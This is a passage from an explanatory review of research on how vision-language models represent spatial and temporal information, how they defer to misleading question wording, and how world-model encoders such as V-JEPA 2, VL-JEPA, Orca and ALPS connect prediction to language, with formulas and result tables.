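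1. Run the model on the picture and, separately, on its mirror image, with the same question.
2. At one layer of the first run, replace some of the activations with those from the mirrored run.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answer with those from the two normal runs.

If P is the probability of the answer that is right for the original picture, the effect of the swap is

shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored).

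A shift of 0 means the swap made no difference, and a shift of 1 means the model answers as if it had received the mirrored picture.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers, which faded after the middle of the network. Swapping the text tokens had a weak effect in the early layers and a strong one after the middle. Swapping only the object names, "dog" and "cat", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. So in those layers, information about the dog's location has moved from the image tokens to the word "dog", and the later layers use the text.

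Kang and colleagues next isolated the part of the word's activation that carries the position. They rendered each object in each of the 16 cells of a four-by-four grid, on random backgrounds, and asked a question such as "Is there a dog?" Let φ(o; i, j) be the activation of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) its average over all 16 cells. The spatial ID of a cell is

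Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [ φ(o; i, j) − φ̄(o) ].

The subtraction removes the part of the vector for "dog" that stays the same wherever the dog is, and averaging across objects removes what is specific to dogs. This leaves one vector for each of the 16 cells. These vectors form a rough grid along the directions that represent horizontal and vertical position, and the vector for the word "left" is closest to those of the leftmost cells.

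To test whether the models use these vectors, Kang and colleagues added them to the activations of object names while the models processed ordinary photographs. Vectors from the right side of the grid made the answer "right" more likely, and vectors from the left side made "left" more likely. The same vectors also shifted answers about whether two objects were near or far apart and whether one object stood between two others. This position code is therefore closer to a shared record than a code that affects only one kind of answer.

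They then tried to reverse the answers of 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The spatial IDs reversed about 64% of answers in the median model, and random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. The random vectors probably reversed so many because they were large. By the paper's formula, each was five times as long as the activation it modified, and a change that large can reverse an answer without carrying any information about position.

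The same method helps to explain wrong answers. When LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B answered incorrectly, the positions carried by the words tended to contradict the picture. The later layers had correctly used the wrong positions. Blurring parts of the pictures suggested that LLaVA's encoder had failed to find the object, while Llama lost the position somewhere between the image and the word. Kang and colleagues call these diagnoses preliminary. They also trained the small model Qwen2-2B with an extra loss that rewards the correct spatial ID. After 3,200 steps, it reached 91% on left–right questions, compared with 85% for the same training without it.

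The researchers repeated the experiments on video, testing time instead of position. They reversed the order of the frames instead of mirroring the image, and used rendered eight-frame clips to get a vector for each moment. In LLaVA-Video, the word "before" was closer than "after" to the vectors for early frames. Adding a late vector to an object's name made the model more likely to answer "after", and adding an early one made it more likely to answer "before". The mirror-swap results were noisier for video than for pictures. The questions were about when something appeared in the clip, so they don't test whether the model follows an object as it moves.

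### Position in the picture and position in the room

In these experiments, changing the internal code changes the model's words, which is evidence that most probing studies lack. The code contains much less information than a world model would. Kang and colleagues explain it as a copy of the position label that every image patch carries. When the word "dog" draws information from the patch showing the dog, it also takes in that patch's label. A linear function of the labels accounts for at least 85% of the variation in the spatial IDs.

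A label of this kind gives a position in the picture but not a distance from the camera. When Kang and colleagues moved an object up or down in LLaVA-1.5 7B's code, the model's answers about whether it was in front of or behind something also changed. The paper contradicts itself on whether "above" goes with "in front" or with "behind", but either way the model mixes height with depth. In photographs taken from eye level, things farther away along the floor appear higher, so treating higher things as farther away often works. It fails for a lamp that hangs above the near end of a table.

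A model that relied only on this code would also get the question about the table and the stove wrong. The shell game is harder still, because once a cup covers the ball, no patch shows it and the word "ball" has no patch to draw from. The code also has no rule for updating itself when a cup moves. It could be part of a world model, supplying the positions of visible things to a later computation that adds depth and motion. However, Kang and colleagues tested only simple questions, and models larger than 14 billion parameters may work differently.

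### When the wording outweighs the video

Even when a model has a good record of the scene, the text of the question can sway its answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models follow the text over the video. Its benchmark, REVEAL, uses videos that conflict with what a user claims, what the question implies or what usually happens.

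In one test, a user who claims to be a video expert describes the clip with one detail changed, such as "mincing" instead of "slicing", and asks whether the description is true. In another, the researchers re-edit a cooking video so that the cook serves the dish before cooking it, then ask about the order of the steps. They also ask the same questions about a completely black video, where the correct response is that nothing is visible. The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether models notice something wrong with a clip. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

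| Test | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a false claim | 89.6 | 78.9 | 48.1 | 38.6 |
| Order of steps in re-edited videos | 94.9 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 16.0 |
| The same questions about a black video | 100.0 | 8.5 | 56.3 | 14.9 |
| Noticing inserted objects, colour shifts or noise | 93.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
| Noticing shuffled frames or cuts | 97.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 2.8 |

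When models made mistakes in the cooking tests, they picked the most plausible-sounding option 56 to 70% of the time. Part of the deference to users comes from instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that produces a chatbot. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of false claims before instruction tuning and 29.1% after. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the best current systems, but the experiments on their internals show how such failures can arise.

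Sethuraman and colleagues compared what Qwen2.5-VL-7B would say next after a real video with what it would say after a black one. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities with

KL = Σ P_real(w) log [ P_real(w) / P_black(w) ],

summed over every possible next token w. If the video makes no difference, this is zero. With a neutral question it was 4.27. With a question that listed the steps of making an omelette and then asked for the last action in the video, it fell to 0.48. When random noise replaced the real video, the corresponding figures were 1.98 and 0.10. The wording had left the video with almost no influence on the answer.

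Following the order listed in the prompt is partly reasonable, since the list supplies an answer, and in an ordinary cooking video that answer would be right. In the re-edited videos the listed order is wrong, but the models mostly still follow it and so answer incorrectly.

Another experiment used linear probes to test, at different stages of the model, for information about whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probes were right 73.1% of the time on the output of the vision encoder, 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model and 51.4% at the eighteenth. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model's expectations about the normal order of events override the evidence. The results fit that account, but the probes could also have failed because the information moved to other tokens. In Kang and colleagues' models, information about position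 moved from the image tokens to the word tokens in the middle layers. Swapping activations between forward and reversed clips at the later layers would help to separate the two explanations.

By contrast, a probe on the vision encoder identified the type of camera movement only 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and later layers did no better. The encoder never supplied a clear signal, so changing the language model could not recover it. Something similar happened when each frame was shown as four copies, each with a different quarter visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about these clips fell from 74% to 8%, although the four copies together contained the whole picture.

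The internal experiments cover only the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models. In these models, the same wrong answer can occur because the encoder misses the fact or because the language model receives the fact but answers from the text instead. The two causes need different fixes.

### Learning verbs by predicting their results

If ordinary training leaves the link between words and the scene this weak, designers could train it directly. Ma and colleagues did so with a small network that starts with some visual knowledge and no knowledge of language. Each training example is a triple of a picture taken before an action, a sentence describing the action, and a picture taken after it. One triple might contain a whole banana, "slice the banana" and the slices. The network practises three tasks on such triples:

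- naming, in which it receives both pictures and predicts the sentence;
- forward simulation, in which it receives the first picture and the sentence and predicts the second picture;
- backward simulation, in which it receives the second picture and the sentence and predicts the first.

The loss adds a language term to a simulation term:

L = L_LM + L_SIM.

L_LM is the usual penalty for giving the right next word a low probability. For pictures, the network predicts the features of each patch, and L_SIM penalises it unless the prediction resembles the true features more than it resembles those of other patches in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between prediction i and true patch j, then

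L_SIM = − average over i of log [ exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij) ].

A network trained with plain squared error could learn to predict an average of the possible outcomes, like the half-fallen box in the earlier example. The contrastive loss discourages this because an average resembles many patches about equally.

The researchers measured word learning by surprisal, the number of bits by which a word surprises the network:

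s = − log₂ P(word | both pictures, the sentence so far).

A word with a probability of 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits, and each one-bit drop in surprisal doubles the probability. The number of training steps the network needed to learn each word was also recorded. The data were 351,044 triples from real videos and 488,703 in which an image-editing program produced the second picture from a photograph.

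The table uses the edited photographs to compare networks trained partly on simulation with one trained only on naming. It separates manner verbs such as "pet" from result verbs such as "slice".

| Share of training (naming / backward / forward) | Final surprisal, manner verbs (bits) | Final surprisal, result verbs (bits) | Steps to learn manner verbs | Steps to learn result verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
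| 50 / 50 / 0 | −0.46 | −0.43 | +2% | −29% |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | −0.15 | −0.12 | +5% | −19% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −5% | −28% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0% | +15% |

Simulation helped the network learn result verbs faster but had almost no effect on how fast it learned manner verbs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the two pictures, which show the outcome that defines "slice" but not the motion that defines "pet". Simulation sped up noun learning less than verb learning, because a single picture is usually enough to learn "banana". With the best mixture, the network reached the halfway point of verb learning in about 32% fewer steps, compared with 11% fewer for nouns.

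The advantage of result verbs is narrower than this suggests. By the end of training, the two kinds of verb had gained about equally. On real videos, the best mixture lowered surprisal by 0.28 bits for result verbs and 0.15 for manner verbs, but the nouns that appeared with them gained about as much (0.25 and 0.17 bits, respectively). The speed measure also has a weakness: it records when a word has made a given share of its own total improvement, not when it reaches a fixed level.

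Simulation does not always help. When naming made up only a third of the training, the network learned result verbs more slowly than with no simulation. Forward simulation alone gave small gains, perhaps because the network can predict much of the second picture by copying the first. Backward simulation requires it to work out what the action changed. With a simpler loss that rewards only similarity to the true patch, training on half naming and half simulation of both kinds did no better on new combinations of verb and object than naming alone (8.57 bits against 8.59). With backward simulation alone in the other half, the figure fell to 7.89 bits.

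To check whether the extra practice with pictures was responsible, Ma and colleagues trained further networks with simulation tasks that paired the sentences with the wrong outcomes. They then tested every network by replacing the second picture with the outcome of a different action. This raised the surprisal of the correct word more in networks trained on matching pairs, so learning which action leads to which outcome had made their choice of words more sensitive to the outcome.

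In these tests the network sees either the second picture or a false one, so the results show that practice at predicting changes helps a network name changes it sees. To test whether the network can also describe a change it has only predicted, an experimenter could leave out the second picture and ask what happened to the banana.

### Spatial structure learned without words

The link might be easier to learn if a network's representations already had the structure that words describe. Fang tested whether exploration alone can produce such structure, using the grid-world network whose activations encode the agent's direction modestly better than an untrained network's do. The network turns the agent's view into 32 numbers, z, and predicts the next z from the current z and the action. It receives no words or rewards.

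Fang took 500 situations and asked whether two situations with nearby positions also have similar z. The closeness of two positions was

1 / (1 + |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|).

The rank correlation between closeness and similarity was 0.144 after training and 0.029 for an untrained network. Exploration therefore had an effect, but a correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

Fang also argues that prediction and spatial structure improve together because both depend on the geometry of the world. Across 20 points in training, lower prediction error went with better readings of direction (r = −0.61). But both improve with training, and when Fang removed the trend over time, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

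In a stronger test, Fang changed the training loss, which includes a penalty that pushes every z towards the same standard distribution. When Fang made this penalty 100 times larger, prediction failed and the accuracy for direction fell to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the network now produced almost the same z for every view, so any ability that depends on its input would have failed. Fang accepts this limitation. Since the experiment contains no language, it bears only on whether a network has something that words could be grounded in.

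### Attaching language to a video predictor

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from video without any text, so it is a natural candidate for such an attachment. Assran and colleagues trained a projector and a language model on top of it. With 18 million training examples, the system answered questions about video roughly as well as versions with other leading encoders. They then increased the training set to 88.5 million examples to see how far the approach would go.

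The result shows that features learned by prediction can support language, but Kim and colleagues' questions about speed showed that language doesn't necessarily use everything in them. Features learned from captions are also a serious alternative. Kim and colleagues used ordinary captions and questions to train a two-billion-parameter model with SigLIP, an image encoder that learned to match pictures with captions. The model's accuracy on minimal video pairs rose from 12.8%, which is below chance, to 48.2% by the end of training.

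*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) changes what the language part of the model predicts. If the question is what will happen when someone flips a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right, but a model that predicts tokens has to treat them as unrelated strings. VL-JEPA instead predicts a single vector for the meaning of the whole answer, and a text encoder places answers with similar meanings close together. A small decoder turns the vector into words when text is needed. The visual part is V-JEPA 2's encoder, unchanged.

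To test the new objective alone, they trained two models on the same data with the same encoder, one to predict vectors that represent meaning and the other to predict tokens. After 15 million examples, the vector model scored 14.8 on describing videos and 41.0% on naming actions, compared with 7.1 and 27.2% for the token model. The vector model also had half as many parameters to train. Both models used the Perception Encoder, which is from a different family than V-JEPA 2, so the comparison is evidence for predicting vectors but doesn't test V-JEPA 2.

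The test that comes closest to measuring a world model gives the system a picture of a scene before and after an action, along with four video clips, and asks which clip shows the action. VL-JEPA chose correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of the other systems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 57.0%, and GPT-4o scored 52.0% when given captions instead of the pictures and clips. VL-JEPA chose by comparing vectors, so it did not have to describe the action in words. Language influenced the result through training with captions, which shaped those vectors.

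Both systems connect language to V-JEPA 2's encoder and leave out its predictor. When a user asks what will happen next, the newly trained language part has to work out the answer from the encoder's features. Those features were shaped by training on prediction, but the language part receives no prediction from V-JEPA 2 itself.

### Predicting inside a space that already contains words

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, made language depend on the prediction itself. They started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which finds the video that best matches a sentence. Its encoder E turns a clip into features, and its readout B turns either features or a sentence into a single vector. A clip and a good description of it get similar vectors. Li and colleagues left E and B unchanged.

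They added a predictor P that imagines the results of a robot's movements. Its input is the current camera frame followed by drawings of the robot's arm along a possible path, and it learns to estimate the features of the video that would follow:

minimise ‖ P(E(frame, drawn arm)) − E(real future clip) ‖².

This training uses video of robots and a record of their movements, but no text. To carry out an instruction, the system predicts what would follow each candidate movement, applies B to each prediction, and chooses the movement whose vector is most similar to the instruction's.

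In the main test, a simulated table holds four cubes and three printed pictures, and an instruction describes which cube to put on which picture. The 288 test tasks use new pictures and descriptions but need the same 12 movements as in training. The system picks from 12 candidate movements, so a random choice would succeed about 8% of the time.

| How the system chose a movement | Success on new tasks (%) |
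|---|---|
| Using the real future clips in place of predictions | 93 |
| Using predicted features of the future clip | 87 |
| Predicting only the final vector for the clip | 61 |
| Ten robot controllers fine-tuned from other models, on average | 22 |
| Generating future video frames, then encoding them | 17 |
| Using the current frame and drawn arm with no prediction | 9 |

Without the prediction, the instruction hardly helps the system choose, so language guides action through the predicted future. The ten controllers, which map pictures and instructions directly to movements, succeeded on 90% of the training tasks. In the new scenes they still moved smoothly but often picked the wrong cube or destination.

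The method depends on the embedding space it borrows. Even with real future clips, it succeeded only 33% of the time with a two-billion-parameter version of the same embedding model, and never with an encoder trained simply to match pictures and text. Predicting two outcomes perfectly doesn't help if the embedding model doesn't distinguish them. Separate software also supplies the candidate movements, and the tests mostly involved picking things up and putting them down.

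On 14 tasks in a more realistic simulation, the system succeeded in all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, succeeded in 25 when given a picture of the goal and the same candidate movements. With a real robot arm, Li and colleagues' system completed 55 of 60 tasks. However, these systems take language as a goal and output a movement. The system can use "put it in the container made of paper" to choose between futures, but it does not describe the one it chooses.

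### One state with several readouts

*Orca* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model that uses one trained network for text, pictures and robot actions. It starts from the video-language model Qwen3.5, and its training has three parts:

L = λ₁ L_next + λ₂ L_event + λ₃ L_QA.

L_next penalises errors in predicting the next frame's features. L_event penalises errors in predicting a frame from an earlier or later event that a sentence describes. L_QA is the ordinary loss for answering questions about video. After this training, the researchers leave the main network unchanged and add small components that turn its activations into a picture or a robot movement. The network's existing word predictor produces text.

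The four-billion-parameter version averaged 51.8% on four question-answering tests about pictures and video, compared with 46.7% for Qwen3.5 at the same size. The gain was uneven, as the table shows.

| Type of question | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Orca-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How actions and time change a scene | 51.9 | 64.1 |
| Motion | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Common sense | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| Spatial relations | 54.7 | 55.3 |

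Questions about change gained most, as one would expect if the model's answers drew on what it had learned by predicting frames. But some of the gain comes from training on extra questions and answers. A version trained only on the question-answering loss, L_QA, scored 48.4%, so that training accounts for about 1.7 of the 5.1 points and the two prediction losses for the other 3.4. The prediction losses made a much larger difference to robot actions, where the score rose from 10.2 to 32.4.

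Orca's text, picture and movement outputs share a network but could rely on different parts of it. The picture and movement components take their input from special tokens that Orca adds for predicting frames, while a written answer can come from any of the network's activations. To test whether text and pictures draw on the same record of the scene, an experimenter could alter the activations so that the predicted picture shows a cup on its side, then ask in words whether the cup is standing. If the answer stayed "yes", the text would not be drawing on the state that produced the picture. *Orca* scores the three outputs separately and doesn't include a test of this kind.

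As training went on, improvements in one of the three outputs also came partly at the expense of the others, and this conflict was sharper in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The Orca researchers take this as a sign that the network needs more capacity. They also acknowledge that the network learns to predict features defined by a fixed vision encoder, which limits its state to what that encoder already represents.

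### Does better state information cost language?

An encoder that keeps precise positions may be hard to connect to words. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 public encoders and one of their own on both counts. They used a small probe to estimate the three-dimensional positions and orientations of objects in simulated robot scenes, both at the current moment and one or three seconds later. They also measured how often each encoder could match a picture with its caption.

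Encoders trained to match pictures with captions were good at matching but mostly poor at capturing the state of the scene. Relative to an early version of ALPS (1.00), the position error was 1.16 for SigLIP 2 and 1.19 for the older CLIP, but 0.87 for DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and 0.83 for V-JEPA 2. Captions rarely give a bowl's position to the nearest centimetre, so training on them does little to make an encoder keep such details.

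Liu and colleagues then tried to add state information to encoders that already matched pictures with captions. They refined each encoder by giving it one crop of a picture and training it to predict the features that its earlier version gives to another crop. To do this, the encoder has to keep its features consistent when the same object appears at a different scale or place in the frame. The table shows the position error and the percentage of pictures matched with the right caption, before and after this refinement.

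| Encoder | Position error before | Position error after | Captions matched before (%) | Captions matched after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 91.7 | 84.2 |
| CLIP | 1.19 | 0.90 | 81.9 | 71.0 |

All three encoders became better at state, and only ALPS kept its connection to language. Liu and colleagues trained ALPS from the start to match captions, write captions, reconstruct pictures and find the same spot in two crops. But the way it connects to language may matter more than this mixture, since a version trained only to match captions also kept most of its matching ability. ALPS compares a picture with text through a plain average of its patch features,

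v ∝ (1/N) Σ W zᵢ,

where zᵢ are the features of the N patches and W is a fixed matrix. If refinement changes each zᵢ by δᵢ, and these changes add up to zero, v stays the same. The features of single patches can therefore become more precise about positions without disturbing the match with words. SigLIP 2 and CLIP summarise a picture in more complicated ways, which do not protect the match like this. SigLIP 2 still lost more than ALPS when Liu and colleagues refined it more gently, so that both encoders' position errors fell by the same 17%.

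The losses show that refinement can break an existing connection, but they don't show that state information and language conflict. Liu and colleagues tested each encoder with its original text component. Building a video-language model involves training a new connector between the encoder and the language model, and that training might repair most of the damage. ALPS also learned only from still pictures, and they report that it is less sensitive to fine differences between actions over time, which matter for verbs such as "open".
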